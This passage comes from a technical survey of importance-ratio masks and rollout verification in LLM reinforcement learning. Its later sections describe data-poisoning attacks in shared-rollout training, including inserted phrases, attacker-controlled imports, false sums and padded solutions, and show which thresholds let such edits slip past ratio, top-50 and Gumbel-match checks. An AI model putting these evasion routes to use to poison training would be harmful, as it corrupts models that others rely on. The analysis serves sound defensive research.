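The first five rows are the settings that *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared under one training recipe. The last row comes from NVIDIA's training-library guide, *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL*, which gives the same bounds for IcePop. NVIDIA recommends the geometric-mean mask for reasoning tasks, on the grounds that removing single tokens can break the logic of a chain of reasoning.

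### Tokens, averages and products

The same response can pass one of these tests and fail another by an enormous margin. Three hypothetical responses show how the tests differ: a 200-token response in which every log-ratio is −0.5, another 200-token response with one token at ratio 0.001 and the rest at 1, and a 2,000-token response in which every ratio is 0.9996.

| Response | Token ratios | Geometric mean | Product |
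|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely throughout | 0.61 each | 0.61 | $e^{-100}$ |
| One very unlikely token | 0.001 once, otherwise 1 | 0.966 | 0.001 |
| Long, with tiny errors | 0.9996 each | 0.9996 | 0.45 |

IcePop keeps every token of the response that is unlikely throughout, because their ratio of 0.61 is above its lower bound of 0.5. The product mask discards all three responses, including the long one whose tokens are almost perfectly matched. The geometric mean gives the most sensible answers here, but a single token affects it less as the response gets longer. A token with ratio 0.001 lowers the average log-ratio by $6.9/n$, so a response of about 7,000 tokens can contain one and still pass the lower bound of 0.999. The median response was longer than that in the workload *CTRL* describes. If the response passes, the token keeps its weight of 0.001, because NVIDIA's rule uses the raw token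 ratios in the responses it retains.

GSPO also uses the geometric mean, but for a different ratio. *Adaptive Layerwise Perturbation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes that ratio with both the numerator and the denominator taken from the trainer, so it starts at one and does not include the gap between sampler and trainer. It limits how far the policy moves within a batch. Yu and colleagues ran GSPO with bounds of 0.9997 and 1.0004, which let a rewarded 1,000-token response become about 1.5 times as probable before its gradient vanishes. For a 16,000-token response, the same bounds allow a factor of about 600, and the whole increase could fall on a single phrase.

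None of the token-level weights takes account of how the text before a token came about. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* shows that the exact correction for the token at position $t$ is the product of all ratios up to and including that token:

$$\rho_{1:t} = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{q(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

If the policy would almost never have written the opening of a response, it would almost never have reached the continuation, so the continuation should count for little even if each of its tokens looks ordinary. Multiplying the ratios of all the tokens so far would account for this, but the product is too unstable to use over thousands of tokens, and its extreme values fall mostly near the end of the response. The paper's substitute, MinPRO, multiplies each token's ratio by the smallest ratio before it.

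If someone edits a response by inserting a token with ratio 0.001 and an honest model continues from there, IcePop removes the inserted token and trains on the continuation at normal weight, while MinPRO multiplies the weight of every later token by 0.001. MinPRO would also reduce weights in honest responses, though by less, because a long response is likely to contain at least one low ratio. In the paper's tests on stale rollouts, where all the samplers were earlier versions of the policy, MinPRO had the highest peak scores among five methods, including GSPO and CISPO.

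### How far apart honest engines are

Yu and colleagues measured the gap directly. They sampled eight responses to each of 2,500 mathematics problems with a fast inference engine and computed the token probabilities again with ordinary training software, using the same weights and 16-bit precision. To separate the disagreement from the model's confidence, they used the difference in log-odds, $\varepsilon$, which determines the ratio exactly:

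$$k = p_{\text{old}} + (1 - p_{\text{old}})\,e^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \log\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

With $\varepsilon = -1$, a token that the trainer gives probability 0.99 has a ratio of 0.994, while one that it gives probability 0.1 has a ratio of 0.43. IcePop therefore keeps the first token and masks the second, although the numerical error is the same. The size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on confidence.

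| | Dense model (14 billion parameters) | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of $\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 99% of tokens within | ±0.34 | ±1.06 |
| 99.9% of tokens within | ±0.69 | ±2.04 |
| Largest | 2.1 | 19.4 |
| Ratio at the 99.9% limits, for a very improbable token | 0.5 to 2 | 0.13 to 7.7 |

The two programs sent a token through different experts in 3.7 of the 24 layers on average, and chose the same experts in every layer at only 8% of positions. The gap widened as they disagreed in more layers. Routing explains only part of the gap, because even where all the layers agreed, the raw scores varied about three times as much as in the dense model. Yu and colleagues suggest that disagreements earlier in the text may affect later tokens.

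The most extreme ratios get worse during training. In the last third of the mixture-of-experts runs, the most extreme ratio in a typical batch was off by a factor of about 13,000 without any correction, and by a factor of millions or more with most of the corrections. These runs also used rollouts up to two versions old, so policy lag explains some of the error. But every sampler was honest, so on such a model, one extremely improbable token is not evidence that a rollout is foreign.

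The effect of low precision is harder to quantify. NVIDIA lists 16-bit training with 8-bit generation as a cause of mismatch, along with the difference in software, but doesn't say how large the effect is. Li, Zhou and Lan's figure of about 0.02 in log-probability per token comes from small dense models, so it probably doesn't apply to a large mixture-of-experts model. Changing the number format doesn't always help. When Yu and colleagues ran both the sampler and the trainer in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, the mixture-of-experts model's accuracy was 31.0%, the same as without any correction.

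On the trained model, tokens with $k_t$ above one accounted for 99.96% of the variance in the ratios. An upper bound therefore controls nearly all of that variance, which is why TIS has no lower bound. Improbable foreign text in a rewarded response has ratios below one, so a lower bound would act on it, but a team that tunes its filter on honest samplers has little reason to add one.

### What the masks cost

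Yu and colleagues trained each variant three times on school mathematics and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks. The model scored 28.9% before training. Their own rule, CIS, caps $k_t$ at $1 + 2.3(1 - p_{\text{old}})$, so the cap is tighter when $p_{\text{old}}$ is high.

| Rule | Share capped or removed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 31.0 |
| TIS, cap 2 | 0.8% of tokens | 31.4 |
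| TIS, cap 1.13 | 4.3% of tokens | 8.9 |
| KPop | 1.3% of tokens | 33.5 |
| IcePop | 3.6% of tokens | 34.2 |
| CIS | 3.8% of tokens | 34.8 |
| Sequence TIS | 13.5% of responses | 32.3 |
| Sequence mask, product | 94.6% of responses | 31.2 |

The product mask discarded almost everything, although responses averaged only about 300 tokens. The two caps in the TIS rows show that a small change in a threshold can ruin a run. IcePop and CIS did well despite acting on nearly as many tokens as the tighter cap, so the number of tokens affected does not reliably predict the harm to training.

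Yu and colleagues report their own rule at the best of eight thresholds, which slightly inflates its result, and its lead over IcePop is small. The differences also shrank on a stronger model, where every method scored between 68.3% and 69.9%. In a variation directly relevant to foreign text, they raised very low weights so that no token counted for less than about half, and accuracy fell to 6.0%, so improbable tokens must keep their small weights even when they come from the model itself.

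The case for masking is weaker on dense models. Ye, Zhang and colleagues found that a token mask raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 35.8 to 36.4 but lowered a four-billion-parameter model's from 66.2 to 65.3. With a sequence mask, the smaller model's reward collapsed. They object to filtering the two factors of the ratio separately. For example, a rewarded token with $k_t = 0.45$ and a later movement of 2.2 has an unremarkable total ratio of 0.99, yet IcePop would remove it because of the first factor, and PPO's clip would remove it because of the second.

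The ordinary clip most clearly hurts training when the rollouts are very old. In *Prosperity Before Collapse*, Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained models on responses generated at least 256 updates earlier, with the sampling policy's probabilities in the ratio's denominator. Accuracy fell by 2.6 to 10.6 points across six models. Without the clip, the stale runs did much better for a while, sometimes matching runs on fresh rollouts, and then collapsed. So the old text still contained most of the useful information, and the clip was discarding it.

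It did so while acting on very few tokens. On a 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens with stale rollouts and 0.05% with fresh ones. Zheng, Zhao and Chen examined 90 million tokens from a stale run of a smaller model and found that tokens with ratios far from one tended to have high entropy, meaning the model was undecided about what to write next. As in MiniMax's runs, the clip often removed words that steer the reasoning, including "First", "Thus", "simplify" and "verify".

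Their alternative, M2PO, sets a budget for the whole batch. It considers the tokens that PPO might clip (rewarded with a ratio above one, or punished with a ratio below one) and removes the most extreme until the rest satisfy

$$\operatorname{mean}\big[(\log r_t)^2\big] \le 0.04.$$

Squaring matters because log-ratios of +2 and −2 would otherwise average to zero. The average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks were as follows.

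| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, stale | GSPO, stale | M2PO, stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 44.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | – | 52.6 |

M2PO removed only 0.06% of tokens on the largest model. The scores come from each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks, which inflates all of them. But on most models, the gap between stale GRPO and M2PO is so large that the inflation is unlikely to explain it.

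M2PO is a weaker defence against foreign rollouts than the clip it replaces. It treats an improbable rewarded token as PPO does, but it can keep a rewarded token with a ratio of 1,000, which PPO would remove. That token's squared log-ratio is about 48. If the other eligible tokens average 0.01, 1,600 of them bring the mean under the 0.04 limit, and the token enters the update with a weight of 1,000. An honest older version of the policy will rarely produce such a token, so the experiments were unlikely to reveal the problem.

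### One token's ratio says little about the distribution

All these rules use one sampled token to gauge the distance between two distributions. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, call the sampled ratio a poor proxy for that distance. Total variation distance, the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, equals half the average of $|r - 1|$ over the sampler's draws, and the value at a single draw can be far from that average.

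Suppose the sampler assigns "Hence", "So" and "But" probabilities of 0.30, 0.69 and 0.01, while the policy assigns them 0.30, 0.01 and 0.69. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.68, but if the sampler draws "Hence", the ratio is exactly one and every ratio mask keeps the token.

DPPO, from *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, limits the divergence instead, but its efficient approximation uses only the sampled token's probability and so returns zero here. In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that such an estimate is a lower bound, so a small value doesn't show that the distributions are close. They bound the error by the probability outside the tracked tokens. If each model puts 1% there, the estimate of total variation is off by at most 0.01. If only "Hence" is tracked, 70% lies outside and the estimate is nearly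 worthless. Their method tracks more tokens until it can decide. Coding agents trained with it solved 37 of 100 test tasks, against 34 with DPPO, and 44 against 41 with a larger model. Each method was run only once, so a difference of three tasks could easily be chance.

A divergence mask also has to decide which updates to remove once the distance is too large. DPPO takes PPO's answer: remove the token if the advantage pushes its ratio further from one. Zhou and colleagues show that this can be wrong. For a sampled token $y$ with a positive advantage, the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ initially changes in proportion to

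$$(p_y - q_y) + \sum_v p_v\,(q_v - p_v),$$

and PPO's test uses only the sign of the first term. Let the policy give three words 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the sampler 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. Rewarding the middle word, whose ratio is 1.5, looks like a step away from the sampler. But it takes most of its probability from the first word, which the policy already overuses, so the divergence falls. The sum is 0.05 − 0.23 = −0.18, and their mask keeps the token where DPPO would remove it. They report better training across several model sizes and precisions.

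This more accurate test doesn't help against foreign text. If the sampler gives "Hence" a probability of 0.9 and the policy gives it 0.001, rewarding "Hence" moves the policy toward the sampler. Both divergence masks are meant to stop the policy from moving away from the sampler, so they keep the token however large the divergence is. The ratio still limits the token's effect by multiplying its gradient by 0.0011. A trainer could instead discard every token where the divergence is large, but that would be a different rule from the ones tested here, and it would depend on the probabilities the sampler reports for many tokens instead of one.

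### Where to set the threshold

A token mask that keeps 99.9% of honest tokens on the dense model needs a range of about 0.5 to 2 for improbable tokens. This range admits any foreign token that the policy is at least half as likely to write as the sampler. Ten such tokens in a row can form a phrase that the policy is a thousand times less likely to write than the sampler, and each token still keeps at least half its weight. The corresponding range for the mixture-of-experts model, 0.13 to 7.7, admits a ten-token phrase that the policy is about 750 million times less likely to write.

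IcePop removes few tokens from text sampled by a similar model. When it removes a token for a low ratio, the sampler's probability for that token exceeds the policy's by at least half of the sampler's probability. At each position, the total variation distance is the sum of this excess over all tokens to which the sampler gives more probability than the policy does. If that distance averages 0.05, the lower bound can remove at most 10% of the tokens, and the upper bound at most another 1.25%.

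A narrow token range filters poorly for the opposite reason. Since the sampler's probability $q$ cannot exceed one, a token's ratio is never below the policy's own probability for it, so a lower bound of 0.8 can only remove tokens to which the policy gives a probability below 0.8. Tightening the range therefore removes tokens where the policy is undecided, as with stale GRPO, but keeps confident, conventional text from a foreign sampler.

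Averaging the log-ratio over the response detects another model's text better, because numerical errors partly cancel while a consistent difference does not. For text drawn from $q$, the average log-ratio is minus the KL divergence per token. Yu and colleagues' measurements imply a geometric mean ratio of very roughly 0.996 for honest responses from their mixture-of-experts model, varying by about 0.003 between responses of 1,000 tokens. Another model with a divergence of 0.05 per token would give about 0.95, varying by about 0.01. A lower bound of 0.98 would separate the two nearly every time.

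By the same estimate, NVIDIA's bound of 0.999 would discard most of that model's honest responses. Most of the dense model's responses, at about 0.9996, would pass. NVIDIA advises watching the share of responses removed and relaxing the bounds if it stays high, which is reasonable when all the samplers are one's own. When strangers run some of them, a high share could also mean that the filter is correctly removing foreign responses, and relaxing the bounds would let those responses in.

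Stale weights make honest rollouts harder to distinguish from foreign ones. Log-ratios with a mean square of 0.04, the most that M2PO allows, correspond to a geometric mean ratio of about 0.98, so an honest sampler with old weights can fall right at the proposed bound. The bound also misses short insertions. Ten tokens with a ratio of 0.001 pass a bound of 0.98 in any otherwise matched response longer than about 3,400 tokens. If the sampler reports its probabilities truthfully, those ten tokens keep their tiny weights, but all the tokens after them get full weight.

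## What can the trainer learn by recomputing log-probabilities?

The sampler supplies the probabilities in an importance ratio's denominator, and the trainer cannot verify them. But the trainer can compute the log-probabilities of a received response under its current policy $p$ and judge whether that policy would plausibly have generated the text. This check needs only the tokens and $p$. The trainer usually uses it to decide whether to include a response in the batch, and uses the ratio to weight each token in the update.

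A ratio mask and a log-probability check can give opposite results for the same token. An inserted token with probability 0.00001 under the policy passes every ratio mask if the sampler's reported probability is the same, but a log-probability check flags it. A token with probability 0.5 under the policy and 0.05 under the sampler has a ratio of 10, but a check that uses only the policy's probability would not flag it.

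The check takes little compute. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to verify the work of companies that run models for others, puts the throughput of a pass over finished text at three to five times that of generation. A trainer already makes this pass when it computes the gradient.

### Testing tokens one at a time

Many samplers draw only from the $k$ most probable tokens at each position. With $k = 50$, a sampler that follows this rule never produces a token ranked below 50th, so the trainer can rank the vocabulary at every position and reject any response that contains one.

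Numerical differences between machines slightly shift the boundary of the allowed set. Karvonen and colleagues kept the top 50 tokens, then narrowed them to the smallest set that held 95% of the probability. When honest samplers ran eight-billion-parameter models on various hardware, about 0.05% of their tokens fell outside the verifier's set. At that rate, 39% of honest 1,000-token responses contain at least one such token. The 95% cutoff probably excluded most of these tokens, since tokens near rank 50 are rarely sampled. A trainer that rejects a response for a single failure should still measure the rate first.

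If the sampler draws from the whole vocabulary, any token can appear, so the test rejects some honest responses by design. A token's rank is also a poor guide to its probability. After "2 + 2 =", a model may give "4" a probability of 0.9999. All other tokens share the remaining 0.0001, yet 49 of them are still in the top 50.

### Testing the whole response

A response can pass at every position and still be very improbable as a whole. The trainer could add up the response's log-probabilities, but a low total is weak evidence by itself that the response is foreign. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, a list of random numbers has a lower likelihood than a list of consecutive ones, even if the model sampled both. The trainer therefore has to compare the total with the total expected given the model's own uncertainty.

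The entropy $H_t$ measures that uncertainty at position $t$. Adding it to the token's log-probability gives

$$d_t = \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + H_t, \qquad H_t = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Suppose the policy gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.33 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). The common word has $d_t = +0.22$ and the rare one has $d_t = -1.98$. The first value occurs in nine draws out of ten and the second in one, so the mean of $d_t$ is zero. The mean is zero for any distribution $p$, as long as the sampler draws from $p$. If the sampler uses a temperature other than 1 or cuts off unlikely tokens, the trainer has to apply the same settings before it computes $d_t$.

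Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the average of $d_t$ converges to zero as a sampled text grows longer. They needed no assumption that the text's statistics stay the same throughout, only that the probabilities of possible tokens stay above some tiny floor. The variance of $d_t$ at one position is $\lambda_t^2 = \sum_v p_v (\log p_v)^2 - H_t^2$, which gives a score for the whole response:

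$$z = \frac{\sum_t d_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t \lambda_t^2}}.$$

If the log-probabilities in a 300-token response have a standard deviation of 0.8 nats per token, their sum has a standard deviation of $0.8 \times \sqrt{300} \approx 13.9$ nats. If someone inserts five tokens that each fall 11.5 nats below expectation, the sum drops by 57.5 nats and $z$ is about −4.1. Where the model is nearly certain of another token, 11.5 nats below expectation corresponds to a probability of about 0.00001. Replacing one token with a plausible alternative 2.5 nats below expectation gives a $z$ of about −0.2, which is within ordinary variation.

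The figure of 0.8 is realistic. Karvonen and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of honest tokens varied by about 0.6 to 0.9 nats across three models. That range includes changes in entropy between positions, so $\lambda_t$ itself would be somewhat smaller.

How suspicious a score of −4.1 is depends on how honest scores are distributed. If they follow a standard normal distribution, about one honest response in 50,000 scores that low. Mudireddy and colleagues leave a result based on the normal distribution to future work and use Chebyshev's bound, which says that at most $1/\alpha^2$ of honest responses score further than $\alpha$ from zero. For $\alpha = 4.1$, the limit is about 6%. They derive the bound informally by treating the tokens as independent draws from the distributions along the given text. A stricter argument gives the same bound if the score uses the expected total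 variance instead of the total variance computed from the response.

Because the other 295 tokens also vary, the scores of these edited responses spread around −4.1, mostly between −6 and −2. Under the normal approximation, a cut-off of −3 would catch about seven in eight of them and reject one unedited response in 740.

The same five tokens are much harder to find in a long response. At 8,519 tokens, the median in the workload *CTRL* describes, the standard deviation of the sum is about 74 nats, so $z$ is only −0.8. Scanning short stretches solves this, because a drop of 57.5 nats within five tokens is 32 standard deviations for that stretch. Scanning doesn't help with the plausible replacement, because an honest 300-token response is likely to contain several equally unlikely tokens.

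Text from another model poses a different problem. If the tokens come from $q$, the expected value of $d_t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[d_t] = H(p) - H(q) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The divergence lowers the score, but a sampler that is less random than the policy has a lower entropy $H(q)$, which raises the score. These two effects can cancel. If the policy gives "So" and "Hence" a probability of 0.5 each, $d_t$ is zero for both words, so a model that always writes "Hence" gets the same score as one that samples from the policy.

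Karvonen and colleagues showed that lowering the sampling temperature could largely defeat a plain likelihood test, which treats only high negative log-probabilities as suspicious. Compressing the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to four bits raised its average negative log-probability from 0.50 to 0.56 nats per token. Lowering the temperature to 0.89 then reduced the average to 0.46, and the test did little better than chance.

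### Four attacks and a top-50 check

Blagoev and colleagues (*Findings of ACL 2026*) tested the per-token check against hostile text. Two of the three researchers work at Gensyn, the company behind the rollout-sharing system SAPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics problems and a coding version of the same size on short Python programming problems. In the main experiments, one of the four participants was malicious and supplied 25% of the responses. Each iteration used 32 problems with 12 responses each, and every attack ran for 100 iterations with five random seeds.

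Blagoev and colleagues made one update per batch and left out both the clip and the KL penalty. Every ratio was therefore one, and the study did not test ratio clipping. (They tried a KL penalty separately, and it gave little protection.)

In each attack, the attacker tried to teach the honest models one bad habit through responses that still earned their reward. For the first three habits in the table, the middle column gives the share of the honest models' responses that showed that habit.

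| Habit | Without a check | With the top-50 check |
|---|---|---|
| Opening with a fixed phrase | almost 100% within 40 iterations | stopped |
| Importing a library that the attacker might control | over 50% | stopped |
| Writing that 2 and 2 make 5 | about 90% | not stopped |
| Writing needlessly long solutions | length more than doubled | not stopped |

In 40 iterations, the honest models received about 3,800 responses with the phrase and three times as many without it. This was enough because a correct response has a large advantage when most of the others are wrong. If three edited responses to a problem are right and nine honest ones are wrong, each edited response has an advantage of 1.73. If four of the honest responses are also right, that advantage falls to 0.85, and if every response is right, it is zero. This fits the finding that most attacks took hold later on three-billion-parameter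 models, which solved more of the problems themselves.

The attacker's share mattered most when all participants contributed to the same groups, and attacks failed there if it was very low. A smaller share made little difference when each participant chose its own problems and supplied all the answers to them, because the attacker then controlled every response in its groups and therefore the average used to compute the advantages.

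Honest participants sampled each token from their model's top 50. As a defence, each participant therefore ran incoming responses through its own model and checked that every token ranked in the top 50. The phrase and the import failed this check. The long solutions passed because the attacker had sampled them from the trained model and selected the longest.

In a summary of the work for Gensyn, Blagoev and colleagues report that the check detected roughly 20% of the false sums. Removing a fifth of the attacker's responses reduces its share of the batch only from 25% to about 21%. They suggest that the model gives "5" enough probability after "2 + 2 =" to put it in the top 50. Training on each response that gets through makes "5" more probable, so the check becomes easier to pass as the attack succeeds.

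The 20% figure also shows that the check reveals little about a text's origin. About 80% of the hand-written solutions with false sums passed, although no model had sampled them. The phrase attack also used ready-made solutions from the dataset, so the check probably caught those responses because of the phrase itself. Blagoev and colleagues don't report how many honest responses the check rejected.

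### When participants run different models

The top-50 check relies on every honest response coming from the checker's own model. If an honest participant runs a different model that picks a token outside the checker's top 50 once in every 1,000 tokens on average, about 26% of its 300-token responses and 63% of its 1,000-token responses fail. Loosening the rule to accept those responses also lets in some edited text.

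Testing each response against the model that supposedly wrote it would require a copy of every participant's model, which Blagoev and colleagues consider infeasible. Rejecting improbable text also removes some of the benefit of mixing models. In the experiments with DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the policy learned most when training gave more weight to improbable tokens from the stronger model.

For mixed networks, Blagoev and colleagues propose a 14-billion-parameter judge model that reads each response and sets its reward to zero if it finds anything false or irrelevant. Because the judge examines content and not probabilities, it works with any mixture of models. It stopped the phrase and the import. The false sums spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned them, and the long solutions got through again. The judge accepted only about 75% of correct solutions from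 the dataset, so it also removed much useful text.

### Fixing the random numbers in advance

A likelihood test can only show whether unlikely tokens appear at the expected rate. Under honest sampling, a token with probability 0.08 comes up about one time in twelve, so a single occurrence doesn't show whether the sampling was honest. To check that occurrence, the trainer needs the random numbers used to sample it.

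Blagoev and colleagues suggest publishing the random seed and reproducing the response, but this works only if both machines produce bit-identical results. In an earlier experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, running the same prompt 1,000 times through the same software produced 80 different answers, even though the sampler always took the most probable token. Once two runs differ in one token, everything after it may differ too. Comparing one token at a time, with the received text as context, is more robust.

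The comparison uses a method called Gumbel-max sampling. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, the sampler takes a uniform random number $U_v$, computes the noise $G_v = -\log(-\log U_v)$, and writes the token with the highest sum of logit and noise:

$$y = \arg\max_v\,(\ell_v + G_v).$$

Over many draws of the noise, each token is chosen in proportion to its probability. Once the noise is fixed, the choice depends only on the logits. Suppose the policy gives "So" a probability of 0.7 (log-probability −0.36) and "Hence" 0.3 (−1.20), and the noise at this position is 0.16 for "So" and 1.30 for "Hence". The sums are −0.20 and 0.10, so the correct token is "Hence". A sampler that outputs "So" has deviated, even though "So" is more probable.

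Karvonen and colleagues measure a deviation by the gap between the highest sum and the sum for the sampler's token, which is about 0.3 here. An honest sampler's logits differ slightly from the verifier's, so it occasionally picks a different token, but almost always one with a small gap. Two machines can pick different tokens only when the two highest sums are within twice the largest difference between the machines' logits.

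Other ways of turning random numbers into tokens are more sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. A common method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number. A small error in one token's probability shifts all the later boundaries. Fanucci and El Hassani found that honest machines disagreed on 3.7% of uncertain tokens with this method and on 1.6% with Gumbel-max.

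The table shows how often samplers agreed with the verifier. The first column comes from Karvonen and colleagues, who tested three models on 2,000 chat prompts and counted all tokens. The second comes from Fanucci and El Hassani, who used a nine-billion-parameter model and counted only positions where no token had a probability of 0.99 or more.

| Sampler | All tokens | Uncertain positions |
|---|---|---|
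| Honest, 16-bit, various hardware and software | 95–99% | 98.6% |
| Eight-bit weights | 97% | 96.3–97.0% |
| Four-bit weights | 92–93% | 85.5% |
| Weights four steps old | – | 97.0% |
| Weights eight steps old | – | 94.9% |
| Right model, different random numbers | 76–85% | – |

The last row shows the level that text reaches by chance, because many tokens are nearly certain regardless of the noise. The 95% in the first row comes from a mixture-of-experts model run with different software. The two dense models reached 99% on every honest set-up.

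Small differences are easier to detect over many tokens. With 300 tokens from the mixture-of-experts model, a batch generated with four-bit weights had a higher average gap than an honest batch more than 99.9% of the time. Storing intermediate results in eight bits took about 3,000 tokens to detect with similar certainty. A temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was still hard to detect with 10,000 tokens.

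Karvonen and colleagues note that, at these sample sizes, the method tests a batch and not each response in it. This suits a customer who wants to know whether a provider runs the promised model, but in training a single poisoned response can matter. Their test closest to an occasional edit simulated a fault that replaced 1% of tokens with a random choice between the two most likely. For the mixture-of-experts model, the average gap did not reveal the fault, but a score that counted only the largest gaps detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens.

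The method also requires access to the weights, knowledge of the exact sampling procedure and control over the seed. Karvonen and colleagues did not evaluate it with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Unlike TOPLOC, the activation check in *INTELLECT-2*, the method tests the choice of tokens.

### Training on the trainer's own token

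Fanucci and El Hassani, writing in November 2026, use the same comparison to change what the policy learns. Both work at Reliquary, the open network on which they report, where a coordinator pays independent operators for the rollouts they supply. The coordinator fixes the noise for every prompt, rollout and position, so a sampler can't try again until it likes the result. The trainer then computes

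$$v^*_t = \arg\max_v\,(\ell^{\,p}_v + G_v),$$

the token its own policy would have drawn at that position, and uses it as the training target. The sampler's tokens remain in place as context. For response $i$, the update follows

$$A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p(v^*_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

When the two tokens differ, the trainer uses the policy's own token as the target, a step called Gumbel substitution. Otherwise, training proceeds as usual. In both cases the target is an exact sample from $p$ given the preceding text, so the average gradient under a constant advantage is zero and the policy no longer drifts toward the sampler. The trainer doesn't need any probabilities from the sampler.

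If someone inserts "All hail to the thief", the trainer raises the probability of "All" only if the policy would have sampled it there itself. After "All hail to the", the policy may well sample "thief" and be trained on it, but this only reinforces a continuation that was already likely and doesn't make the policy more likely to begin the phrase. A false "5" becomes the target only as often as the policy would have sampled it, whereas in the top-50 test every accepted "5" was reinforced.

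Fanucci and El Hassani found that, with honest samplers, dropping the tokens that disagree and training only on the rest made the unwanted push under a constant advantage about 3.5 times as large as with no correction. This is plausibly because improbable tokens mismatch more often, so dropping them favours tokens that are already likely. With substitution, the measured drift stayed at or near the numerical floor, and without any correction it was at least 170 to 4,800 times as large.

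The trainer also uses the comparison to decide which rollouts enter the batch. A rollout needs a match rate of at least 0.90 at uncertain positions, no gap above 8 nats, and a gap of at most 1 nat at the token that ends the response. The last limit stops suppliers from cutting responses short. The trainer rejects a whole group if its combined match rate is below 0.90 or if any rollout in it has a match rate below 0.5.

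The limit of 8 nats is loose. If someone chooses a token without regard to the noise, its chance of staying within a gap of $g$ is

$$\Pr[\text{gap} \le g] = \frac{p_y}{p_y + (1-p_y)\,e^{-g}}.$$

A token with probability 0.00001 passes the limit about 3% of the time, and five in a row pass about once in 50 million times, while a token with probability 0.08 passes 99.6% of the time. In a response with 300 uncertain positions, the match-rate floor allows 30 disagreements, but an honest sampler produces only about four. Someone could therefore change around 25 plausible tokens and the response would still pass. Substitution then has to keep those tokens out of the targets.

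Both limits are loose because the samplers' weights are often old. In one calibration test, honest rollouts from current weights never had a gap above 0.2 nats, but the largest gap reached 3.9 nats when the test simulated weights four steps old. Fanucci and El Hassani lowered the match-rate floor to 0.90 after lag caused an honest sampler to fall below the earlier floor. The thresholds were safe at their production learning rate, but at 2.5 times that rate, four of 384 honest coding rollouts exceeded the 8-nat limit.

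For samplers that use the published noise, the match rate also limits how far $q$ can be from $p$. The disagreement rate is at least the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}$ between the two distributions and at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}/(1+\mathrm{TV})$, so a match rate of 0.90 means an average distance between about 0.05 and 0.10 at uncertain positions. The trainer gets this range from the tokens alone, without the reported probabilities that ratio masks use to estimate the distance.

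### What happened on an open network

From 22 October to 2 November 2026, Fanucci and El Hassani trained a nine-billion-parameter model for 158 steps on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 supplier accounts. The average match rate was 0.979, and the trainer replaced 1.21% of tokens with its own choice. Over the first 131 steps, the limits excluded about 1.5% of individual rollouts, and group rejections excluded at most another 1%.

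On mathematics problems, the suppliers' match rates clustered near the laboratory values for different number formats, suggesting which format each supplier used even though almost none had declared it. Early in the run, one supplier's rollouts matched as little as 58% of the time, and the trainer rejected eight of its groups. Fanucci and El Hassani could not tell whether that supplier was cheating or had a fault. They did not test deliberately poisoned text, so only the method's formula supports the claim that it protects against an inserted phrase.

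The model improved on all eight benchmarks, from 17.3% to 43.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and from 64.8% to 68.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions. There is no comparable run without substitution, and according to the paper, uncorrected training can also last a long time at this learning rate. The evidence that substitution prevents collapse comes from tests on the two-billion-parameter model, where uncorrected training failed. Two runs with substitution stayed stable and ended with rewards of 0.82 and 0.81, slightly below the reward reached by correcting with the sampler's true probabilities.

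Substitution leaves some bias in the gradient because the contexts and rewards still come from the sampler's text. If the sampler wrote "But" where the policy would have written "So", and the answer was right, "So" gets the credit even though the solution continued from "But". Fanucci and El Hassani continued mathematics solutions from both tokens at 1,000 such positions. The expected reward differed by 0.096 on average, compared with 0.103 at similar positions where the tokens agreed. These disagreements were no more consequential than other uncertain choices, at least in mathematics.

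Where a gap exceeds 3 nats, the coordinator substitutes the trainer's token and scores the response again, but only after the update. In 70 groups, the reward changed and the supplier lost its pay, but the model had already been trained on those groups. Match rates on instruction-following and tool-using tasks fell from about 0.985 to between 0.95 and 0.97 during the run, and Fanucci and El Hassani have not established why. The drop leaves honest rollouts closer to the floor.

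The guarantee against drift holds only if the sampler chooses each token without using the noise for later positions. But the sampler receives the noise for the whole response at once, so it can choose earlier text to influence which tokens the trainer will pick later. The thresholds limit this influence but don't eliminate it. Revealing each position's noise only after the sampler has committed to the preceding text would prevent the sampler from using later noise, but it would then have to wait for the coordinator at every token.

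## Does a KL penalty stop the policy from learning foreign text?

Log-probability checks let plausible edits through, so a second limit on what the policy learns may be useful when training on outside text. A KL penalty seems suited to this because it grows as the policy moves away from its reference model. If the reference model would never open a solution with "All hail to the thief", a policy that stays close to it shouldn't either.

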